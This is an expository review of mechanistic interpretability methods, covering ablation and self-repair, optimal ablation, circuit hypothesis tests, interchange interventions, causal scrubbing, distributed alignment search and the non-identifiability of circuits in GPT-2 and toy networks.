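Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. That can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, another made up for some of the loss.

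Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablated component, for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is how much its output alone adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. For some tokens, the model did better without the head.

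Part of the repair happens because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing logits. The outputs of heads that favour the right answer tend to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing one of these heads makes the stream smaller, and the division then amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect.

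Another part of self-repair comes from components that cancel earlier ones. If one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task to two heads, which Wang and colleagues had labelled negative name movers.

An ablation can therefore make an important head look unimportant. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about what this means for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the others and would still stand out if their measured effects shrank. Borderline components are easier to miss, and on a narrow task the model may repair the damage completely.

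Another worry is that ablation puts the model into states that no input could produce. The model never learned to handle such states, so a fall in performance may show only that the replacement disrupted it. Zeroing is especially risky because it changes the magnitude of the residual stream the most. In one case, zeroing a head that supported the correct answer raised that answer's logit.

### Optimal ablation and hypothesis tests

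Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to separate the two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component was telling the rest of the model about the input. Spoofing is the harm from whatever the replacement tells it instead. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's activation with the constant that does the least harm on average over the task:

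$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

Here $M_A(X,a)$ is the model's output when component $A$ has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its distance from the normal output. A constant carries no information about the particular prompt, so if zeros, averages or randomly drawn activations move the output further from normal than $a^*$ does, the extra distance must be due to spoofing.

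For the median component in the indirect-object task, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing the component, 33.0% as much as substituting its average value, and 17.7% as much as substituting values from random prompts. Most of the damage researchers had measured with those three methods was a side effect of the replacement.

Wang and colleagues' circuit also compared better with other circuits under optimal ablation. An automatic search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less error than theirs under the other methods, whereas the best circuit of the same size under optimal ablation had only 29% less. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, because a circuit built on careful study presumably contains the important parts. That is reasonable, but it assumes the circuit is roughly right, so the result can't also be independent evidence for the circuit. The fitted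 constants may also carry information that holds across the whole task, such as that a name comes next, in which case the circuit wouldn't need to supply it.

A different reply is to ask whether a score could be due to chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), set three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outperform the full model on about half of the prompts and do worse on the other half.
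- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Researchers tried the three tests on six known circuits. The two circuits from compiled transformers passed all three. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, as did another GPT-2 circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

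A circuit that falls only slightly short of the full model on every prompt still fails the equivalence test, because the test counts how often the circuit does better and ignores by how much. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, which is hard to attribute to chance. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the circuit for years, with little change in faithfulness. Passing is also limited evidence, since they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

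They also found that replacing either GPT-2 circuit's activations with those from a similar prompt did more damage than replacing the whole model's. If damage measured only lost information, replacing the whole model's activations should do at least as much damage. Spoofing would explain the result, because replacing only the circuit's activations creates conflicting signals within the model, while replacing all of them keeps the signals consistent.

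### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark fixes the tasks, the models and the prompt that supplies each replacement activation, so that scores are comparable. They also note that researchers use "faithfulness" for two aims. Some want to find the components that help the model do a task, while others want the components that reproduce its behaviour, including those that work against the right answer.

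The benchmark scores a method on circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and plots faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a constant faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best. Only CMD penalises a circuit for outperforming the model, so it is clearly the more relevant measure for choosing between accounts of what a model does.

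*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on hidden test prompts. The best CMD on the indirect-object task was between 0.01 and 0.03 for each of four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. On harder school science questions, the best CMD for Llama 3.1 was 0.18. A method that estimates edge importance from gradients had a CMD of 0.04 on the indirect-object task in Gemma 2, but a CPR of 3.20. These scores must come from different circuits, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 3.20 are on average at least 2.20 away from 1. Presumably the ranking for CPR favoured edges that help the right answer, while the ranking for CMD included edges with strong effects of either sign.

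The two measures still rank newer methods differently. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model, but it had a worse CMD, averaging about 0.92 against JuntaLearner's 0.24. On Llama 3.1, the method in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) had a better CMD than all of the original benchmark's methods on three of five tasks and came second on the other two.

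A good CMD doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right edges. Mueller and colleagues checked this on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, measuring how often each method ranked a true edge above a false one. Ablating edges one at a time had given the best CMD on GPT-2's indirect-object task, 0.02, but it scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, worse than a random ranking at 0.44. They suggest they may have run it on too few examples. The gradient method with the best average CMD scored 0.71, while a simpler one that used averages and had much worse CMDs scored 0.78. These results come from one artificial model, but the check can't be repeated on natural models because, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes, there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Newer software such as *CircuitKIT* (2026) runs six diagnostics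 on each circuit, with matched baselines, instead of relying on one score.

### Two accounts of the same components

A faithfulness score depends on which circuit is tested, not on the algorithm that the circuit is said to implement. If two accounts name the same components, connections and token positions, a researcher testing either one ablates the same things and gets the same score, so even a faithfulness of 0.99 would support both accounts equally.

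Other ablations can sometimes distinguish between competing accounts. If either of two heads is enough under one account but both are necessary under the other, knocking out one head will tell the accounts apart. If the accounts differ on whether a component carries a constant signal or information about the input, the researcher can compare the effects of replacing its activations with zeros and with values from other prompts, as Yavuz did with the neurons for capital cities.

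These comparisons reveal little about what the information is. The S-inhibition heads, for instance, might reduce the name movers' attention to the word "John", or to the position where "John" first appeared. Both accounts involve the same heads and predict the same 87%. To distinguish them, Wang and colleagues had to copy activations from sentences built so that the name and position signals conflicted. Both signals had an effect, and position had the larger one.

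## Testing accounts by the interventions they predict

Wang and colleagues could separate the name signal from the position signal because the account based on each signal predicted a different output after the same swap. Researchers call patching an interchange intervention when they use it to test an account's predictions. They take an activation from a run on the source input and paste it into a run on the base input.

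### Swapping part of a sum

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses the example of a small network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Suppose the network always gets the right answer, but two researchers disagree about whether one of its hidden neurons holds $a+b$ or $b+c$.

They run the network on the source (5,1,6) and save the neuron's activation. Then they run it on the base (2,3,4), replacing the neuron's activation with the saved one. If the neuron holds $a+b$, it contributes 5 + 1 = 6, the rest of the network adds the base's $c$ = 4, and the output is 10. If it holds $b+c$, it contributes 1 + 6 = 7, the rest of the network adds the base's $a$ = 2, and the output is 9.

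An output of 10 would count against the $b+c$ account. An output of 9 would count against the $a+b$ account, but it would be poor evidence for $b+c$. Since $b+c$ is 7 in both inputs, a neuron that did nothing would also leave the output at 9, the network's normal answer for the base. The source (5,1,8) is a better choice because the output should then be 10 if the neuron holds $a+b$, 11 if it holds $b+c$, and 9 if it does nothing. With (5,1,7), however, both accounts predict 10. Researchers therefore need many pairs of inputs, including plenty on which the rival accounts disagree.

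Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps whose result the account predicts correctly. It has to be compared with chance, which is about 50% on a balanced true-or-false task.

The ideal behind the score is causal abstraction, which extends to interventions the consistency that Méloux and colleagues require of the mapping $\tau$ from activations to variables. An algorithm $A$ is a causal abstraction of a network $N$ when

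$$\tau\big(N_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some activations $I$ to values $i$. Intervening and translating must therefore give the same result in either order. A perfect IIA is weaker evidence than this, because researchers normally paste in only activations that some real input produced, and they compare only the final outputs.

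### Swaps that should change nothing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) describes a test that uses only swaps that should preserve the network's performance if the account is correct. Researchers may replace a component's activation with its activation on any input for which, according to the account, the component has the same value. They may also replace anything that is unimportant according to the account with its value on any input.

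Suppose one account of the adding network says that the neuron holds $a+b$. If researchers run the network on (2,3,4) but replace the neuron's activation with the one from a run on (1,4,9), the output should still be 9, because 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 are both 5. If the neuron really holds $b+c$, the output will be 2 + 13 = 15. The $a+b$ account also implies that the neuron ignores $c$, so researchers should be able to feed the neuron a $c$ from a third input, while the rest of the network receives the original one, without changing the output.

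The full algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making permitted swaps at random at every step. It treats each path through the network separately, so a single run can mix activations from many inputs. Researchers then compare the network's average performance with and without the scrubbing, which should be about equal if the account is right.

To calculate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), researchers need an account they can run as an algorithm, because they have to know what it would output after each swap. Causal scrubbing needs only a rule for which inputs count as equivalent at each component. It also tests the whole account at once, including the claim that everything else is irrelevant, whereas an interchange intervention usually changes only the variables the account names. But scrubbing never checks that a different value changes the output in the right way.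 And because it compares averages, errors that help on some inputs can offset errors that hurt on others.

Causal scrubbing favors vague accounts. An account on which every detail of the input matters at every component permits no real swaps, so it gets a perfect score. Redwood Research sensibly suggests starting with a broad account and gradually making it more specific while watching the score. But two accounts' scores are hard to compare unless the accounts are about equally specific. A specific account that loses a little performance may be more useful than a vague one that loses none.

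Neither method catches the mistake of attributing an addition to the component when a later layer performs it. Suppose the disputed component is a pair of neurons that holds $a$ and $b$ separately, and a later layer adds them. Replacing (2,3) with (1,4) leaves the output at 9, and replacing it with (5,1) gives 10, as would happen if the component had already added them.

### Learning what to swap

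Researchers can only make these swaps if they know where the network stores a variable, which may not be in any particular neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only when both are 1. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get the activations of two hidden neurons, and outputs "true" if these add up to more than 1.8.

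Suppose the account is that the network represents the two inputs separately and then checks both. With the base (0,1) and the source (1,1), swapping in the source's first input should change the answer to "true". If researchers swap the first neuron, the total is only about 1.54 and the answer stays "false". But if they undo the 20-degree rotation, swap the first coordinate and then rotate back, the total is about 1.88 and the answer is "true". The account was right, and the first test failed because it swapped a neuron instead of the coordinate that represents the first input.

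Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions to swap. For each pair of base and source inputs, the method rotates both activations, replaces the chosen number of coordinates in the base activation with those from the source, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network, by gradient descent so that the outputs match the account's predictions more often. A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the number of dimensions.

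Geiger and colleagues used DAS to compare three accounts of the first layer of a small network that receives four objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The scores below are for a network with 16 neurons per layer and the largest subspace they tried on it.

| What the layer holds, according to the account | IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.90 |
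| Which object came first | 0.52 |

A search over groups of individual neurons had found at most 0.60 for the account with both pairs, so learning the rotation made a big difference. The account with only the left pair isn't really a rival, because a network that checks both pairs also checks the left one. The account on which the layer passes on the first object is a rival, and it did no better than chance. (These are the best of three runs, on the same data that the researchers used to fit the rotation.)

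A second experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100%. The researchers then learned another rotation inside this subspace and found that they could swap the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 97–98%. So the subspace held the two words side by side, as in the mistake with $a$ and $b$, and later layers could work out the relation between them. In the network that compares pairs of objects, the same attempt to split the subspace scored 50–51%, which supports the claim that this network stores whether the objects match.

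### The dispute over dormant pathways

A learned swap can also produce the right output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a toy network with three hidden units. Given a number $x$, the units hold $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals $x$. Only the third unit carries the input through to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0.

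We can also swap along a direction that mixes the first two units equally, with $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 5$ as the source. The inputs differ along this direction because the first unit varies, and the swap adds half of the first unit's difference to each of the two units. The units go from (1,0,1) to (3,2,1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what a successful swap should give. But the third unit still holds 1, and the output changed only because the swap turned on the dormant unit.

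Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search for the position signal in the indirect-object task, separately in the residual stream after layer 8 and in that layer's feed-forward neurons, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. They also tested each direction after removing its disconnected part, meaning the part that can't affect later computation. Many directions in the feed-forward layer are disconnected, because 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 output dimensions. For the residual stream, they counted whatever the name mover heads' attention can't use as disconnected. Their main measure is how much of the model's preference for the right name disappears. Above 100%, the model prefers the other name on average, as it should after a successful swap.

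| What they swapped | Preference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Intervening on the learned direction in the feed-forward layer has an effect that intervening on the whole layer does not, and most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that is normally irrelevant. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the layer is very unlikely to have learned the original direction. The direction in the residual stream keeps its effect without the irrelevant part. It is also similar to the direction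 that most affects where the name movers attend, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", arguing that directions everyone considers sound would also fail the test. In the toy network, the third unit is plainly the right unit to swap. But if you remove the part of its direction that can't affect the output and swap along the rest, the output is only 1.8 instead of 5.

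This counterexample is weaker than it looks because it depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and with that correction the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales its vectors. They expect rescaling to make the problem worse, but in the toy network it removes it. However, the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction can affect it, and both vectors reduce to that direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. GPT-2's feed-forward layer has 768 output dimensions, so the test isn't trivial there.

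Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the drop in the model's preference for the right name, because that drop can be large in percentage terms without changing the answer. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone, but the model still gives the same answer. The direction in the feed-forward layer flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. When they ran DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head had an IIA of about 0%, including the two whose removal from the full set did the most damage, so the standard they apply to the feed-forward layer would rule out those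 heads too.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned directions that change which city a larger GPT-2 model names for a landmark. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to fit the account "give the source's answer", which is true of any model that knows the answer. The direction would probably fail on other facts.

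Both sides find the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither thinks the feed-forward layer carries much of it. They disagree about what an account is for. Wu and colleagues treat an account as a stand-in for the network, and a high IIA gives people confidence to reason about the stand-in instead. On this view, whatever a swap reveals is a fact about the network's geometry, and they think interpretability methods should be able to find it. Makelov and colleagues want an account to identify what the network uses when nobody intervenes on it, so they consider a direction that works through a dormant pathway wrong, however well it controls the output.

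Researchers who disagree about a component's ordinary role need the second kind of account, so a successful swap isn't enough for them. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the swap, and checking separately which components write to the learned direction and which read it. They admit that nobody has a settled definition of the true explanation. Even in their toy, rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction look like the sound one. Their case in GPT-2 rests on treating heads and feed-forward layers as natural units, which is reasonable given how differently they behave, but is still an assumption. (Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the version of their paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024.)

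### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, which are linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some networks seem to store information non-linearly, so it is natural to try more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

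- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition lets the map recover the original inputs from the activations, so it can compute the algorithm's output after a swap. The third lets it produce an activation that makes the network give this output. The map can therefore implement the algorithm itself, whatever the network does. Real networks probably come close to meeting the conditions. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if rounding is ignored.

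The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one, using small invertible neural networks as maps on the task of comparing pairs of objects. With linear maps, the IIA for the account with both pairs fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the non-linear maps it was close to perfect in all three layers, so the test could no longer show where the network does the comparison. Even for a network with random weights, which can't do the task, the IIA was above 80%. For the account in which the network passes on the first object, it stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for this account, since the first object seems recoverable from the activations.

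The results were starker for language models. The experiments used Pythia models on the indirect-object task and tested an account on which the model detects the order of the names and then picks one. The non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task, even when fully trained. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

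The theorem doesn't apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, so IIA becomes informative again. But the result then depends on an assumption about how the network stores information, which can't be tested with IIA alone. If a linear map fails, either the account is wrong or the network stores the variable nonlinearly. Linear maps may also give misleadingly high scores. Sutter and colleagues sometimes got an IIA higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned some of the task itself.

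Testing on new kinds of input also helps. A non-linear map trained on one set of names had low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) when tested on another, so it had partly memorised its training names. This check is easy to run, and there is little reason to skip it. But it would not have exposed the dormant pathway in GPT-2, because Makelov and colleagues had used a linear map and had already tested it on new names, places and sentence templates.

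### Axioms for a valid account

Another response is to check the steps inside the network as well as its output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, set out four testable axioms. They divide the network and the account into the same number of steps. A function $\alpha$ translates activations into the account's terms, and a function $\gamma$ translates back. Each axiom has to hold on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs:

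1. **Prefix equivalence.** Running the network up to any step and translating the result gives what the account gives at that step.
2. **Component equivalence.** Each step of the account, given the translated activations from the network's previous step, gives the translated result of the network's own step.
3. **Prefix replaceability.** Replacing everything up to any step with the account's version, and translating back, leaves the network's output unchanged.
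4. **Component replaceability.** Replacing any single step in this way also leaves the output unchanged.

If $t_{\le i}$ is the network up to step $i$ and $h_{\le i}$ is the same part of the account, the first axiom reads

$$\Pr_x\big[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Researchers can estimate $\varepsilon$ for each axiom by counting failures on test inputs. They need the axioms about prefixes because small errors add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on as many as 20%. According to Palumbo and colleagues, Nanda's original evidence for the Clock resembles component equivalence and component replaceability, but it included neither test of prefixes.

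They criticise IIA and causal scrubbing for testing mainly outputs, which lets an account pass even if its intermediate steps don't match the network's. They applied their axioms to the modular addition network and to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with five true-or-false variables can be satisfied. On their account, the transformer's first layer breaks the formula into clauses and its second tries out assignments of the variables. They report that both accounts satisfy the axioms, which they consider necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They also add two informal axioms that they leave for future work.

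The four formulas put no limit on $\alpha$, which leaves a gap much like the one Sutter and colleagues found. In the earlier example, the component holds $a$ and $b$ side by side, but the account being tested is that it holds their sum. If $\alpha$ adds the two numbers while translating, and $\gamma$ turns a sum $s$ back into the pair $(s, 0)$, this account passes all four axioms even though the component never adds anything. Restricting $\alpha$ to linear functions wouldn't help, since addition is linear. The test Geiger and colleagues used on BERT would expose the error. If researchers can swap $a$ alone inside the component, so that the base (2,3,4) and the source (5,1,6) give 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, then the component still holds the two numbers separately.

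## When several accounts pass the same tests

When several incompatible accounts pass every test on a fixed list, researchers can't use those tests to tell which one is right. They call this non-identifiability, a term from statistics. To find out how common it is, they have to search deliberately for rival accounts, and in a small enough network they can try nearly all of them.

### An exhaustive search in a tiny network

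Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits made no errors. For each of these, they worked layer by layer, listing the logic gates each neuron could be computing, given the gates already assigned to the neurons that feed it.

A neuron's activations often fit more than one logic gate. For example, a neuron whose activation is 0 for the input (0,0), 0.5 for (0,1) and (1,0), and 1 for (1,1) computes OR if any activation above 0.25 counts as "true", and AND if only those above 0.75 do. The number of possible readings multiplies across a circuit, and the 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

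The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and searching for neurons that might hold the intermediate values. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula. These are mappings with an IIA of 1 that no other mapping extends to cover more activations. They tried only two formulas, although they counted 56 that a network of this depth could implement.

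These totals probably exaggerate how much there is to disagree about. Some of the 159 mappings put the same formula in different places, which may only mean that the network stores the same value in two places. Differences in location can't explain the many readings of a single circuit, but some of those readings come from treating every neuron as a logic gate. The neuron in the example averages its inputs, and OR and AND are two ways of rounding that average.

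The numbers also grow quickly with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with formulas. They left out networks in which they found no valid account. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

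The number of accounts per gate fell as networks had to learn more gates at once, up to four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. It did not clearly change beyond four. Language models learn far more tasks, which might lower the number, but they are also far larger, so the net effect is hard to guess from these experiments.

Unlike language models, the networks also had no attention and only two inputs. The largest one that Méloux and colleagues tried distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which are only three neurons wide. They could not search the earlier layers of 128 neurons. The result shows little more than that a bigger network can contain a small ambiguous part.

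### Several circuits for one task in GPT-2

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for a second circuit that overlaps little with the first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. Its method learns which edges to keep while setting all the others to zero, then repeats the search with a penalty for reusing those edges.

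Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, both ranked the right name higher every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, although average accuracy was 99.6%. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits with at least 91% accuracy overlapped by 5–11%.

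Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the task and that all of them are active in normal use, but one of their results gives some reason to doubt this. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the few edges the circuits share are essential, or the other remaining parts of the model interfere with the second circuit. The second circuit can do the task alone, but a truly independent mechanism would also keep the model working after the first circuit was removed.

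They also found a three-edge circuit that gets 86.7% of the sentences right. It runs from the input to the first feed-forward layer, then to one attention head, then to the output. That head is one of the two heads Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, which normally make the right answer less likely. The circuit includes no edges into the part of the head that sets its attention weights, so the head should attend equally to every word. If it still suppresses the names it attends to, it will suppress "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once. The circuit would then get the right answer by counting names, a quite different mechanism from the one Wang and colleagues describe.

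No search that excluded all three edges found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. But when the researchers split the sentences by the order of the names and searched each half separately, they found good circuits without these edges. So the three edges look indispensable only when both name orders are treated as one task.

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that circuits with little overlap should be expected. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's outputs on the test prompts, so that a circuit's effect is the sum over its edges. There are $\binom{E}{s}$ ways to choose $s$ edges out of $E$. Now divide the range of possible effects into $K$ small boxes. If

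$$\frac{\binom{E}{s}}{K} > 1 + V_\tau$$

where $V_\tau$ is a limit on how many circuits can overlap with any given one by more than a chosen fraction $\tau$, then some box must contain two circuits with little overlap. These two have almost the same effect on the logits. And if the full model's top answer leads by a margin $\gamma$, a circuit whose logits all stay within $\gamma/2$ of the model's will give the same answer.

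The theorem assumes that edges add up (ignoring normalisation), that their effects are close to linear, and that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's. The result depends mostly on this last assumption, because the counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other, not that either agrees with the model.

The counting condition also becomes harder to meet as the test gets longer, because every extra prompt multiplies the number of boxes. The proof treats each head or feed-forward layer as one edge, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. With one output per prompt and only two boxes per output, 156 prompts already give $2^{156}$ boxes, so the guarantee no longer holds. The experiments use finer edges, which would allow more prompts before this happens. The theorem makes it plausible that several circuits exist, but the experiments are much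 better evidence.

### Sufficient groups of neurons

Yavuz could test every subset of neurons in real language models only by limiting the search to a group of 12, which has 4,096 subsets. For the riddle about *The Lion King*, the smallest subset that made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar" had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

Whether a group contained two separate subsets that each changed the preference depended a lot on how confident the model had been. This happened in 13 of the 15 riddles where the right answer originally led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. (Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.)

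Separate sets of neurons could each be enough to change a model's answer simply because that answer has a small lead. If each of 12 neurons can lower the lead by 1 logit, any four can overcome a lead of 3.5 logits, so the group contains three sufficient sets with no neurons in common. Overcoming a lead of 6.5 takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. Finding two sufficient subsets may therefore depend more on how close the model was to changing its answer than on how many mechanisms it has.

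### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Having many circuits matters less if they all carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues concluded that theirs do, and repeated searches support this conclusion. In the largest Pythia model they tested, only 21–27% of edges reappeared in all three searches with the same class of tokens, but in every model, circuits were about as accurate on another search's test data as on their own. Edges found with only one class of tokens also helped on the other classes 81–97% as much as on their own.

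Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation of how high-risk systems work, so Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same statement about a model. Mahale combined published options for seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation and the metric, to get 15,840 settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about its size and whether it lies mostly in early, middle or late layers.

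The claims disagreed for 73.2% of pairs of settings. The most common claim was a large circuit mostly in early layers (41.1% of the total), followed by a small circuit mostly in late layers (28.5%).

Much of the disagreement is about circuit size. When size was held fixed and left out of the claim, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. Even 27.1% may overstate the conflict, because Wang and colleagues' circuit detects the repeated name in early layers and copies the other name in late ones, so "mostly early" and "mostly late" could describe different parts of one mechanism.

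Mahale tested this possibility by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.015. It is defined as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

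Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agree on 78–93% of examples in all but the smallest model. This is weak evidence that the circuits fail on the same examples, because accurate circuits would often agree even if their errors were unrelated. Two such circuits that are each right 92% of the time would agree on $0.92^2 + 0.08^2$, or about 85%, of examples. The average accuracies in those four models ranged from 88% to 96%, which would give 79–92% agreement by chance alone.

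The circuits also differed in quality. Makou and colleagues chose their settings to keep circuits faithful, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. A circuit that is right only half the time is a weak rival account. Where average accuracy was highest, raw agreement reached 92%, much like Makou and colleagues' figure, but kappa stayed below 0.05.

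Kappa doesn't establish whether two circuits share a mechanism either, since they might run the same algorithm but fail on different prompts because each search dropped different minor edges. The transfer tests are better evidence about mechanisms, and Mahale's study has no equivalent. Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between classes of tokens in the full model, and the output followed the source at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. This supports a shared mechanism in the full model, but it doesn't test the extracted circuits.

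Both studies can therefore be right about their main question. Makou and colleagues mostly kept the search procedure fixed and varied the tokens, and they found the same pattern in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement. Mahale varied the procedure and showed that analysts who make different reasonable choices can reach different claims. This result is a good reason not to present one extracted circuit as the mechanism, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 has many mechanisms. Mahale's study also covers only one model and one task.

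### How far stricter tests narrow the field

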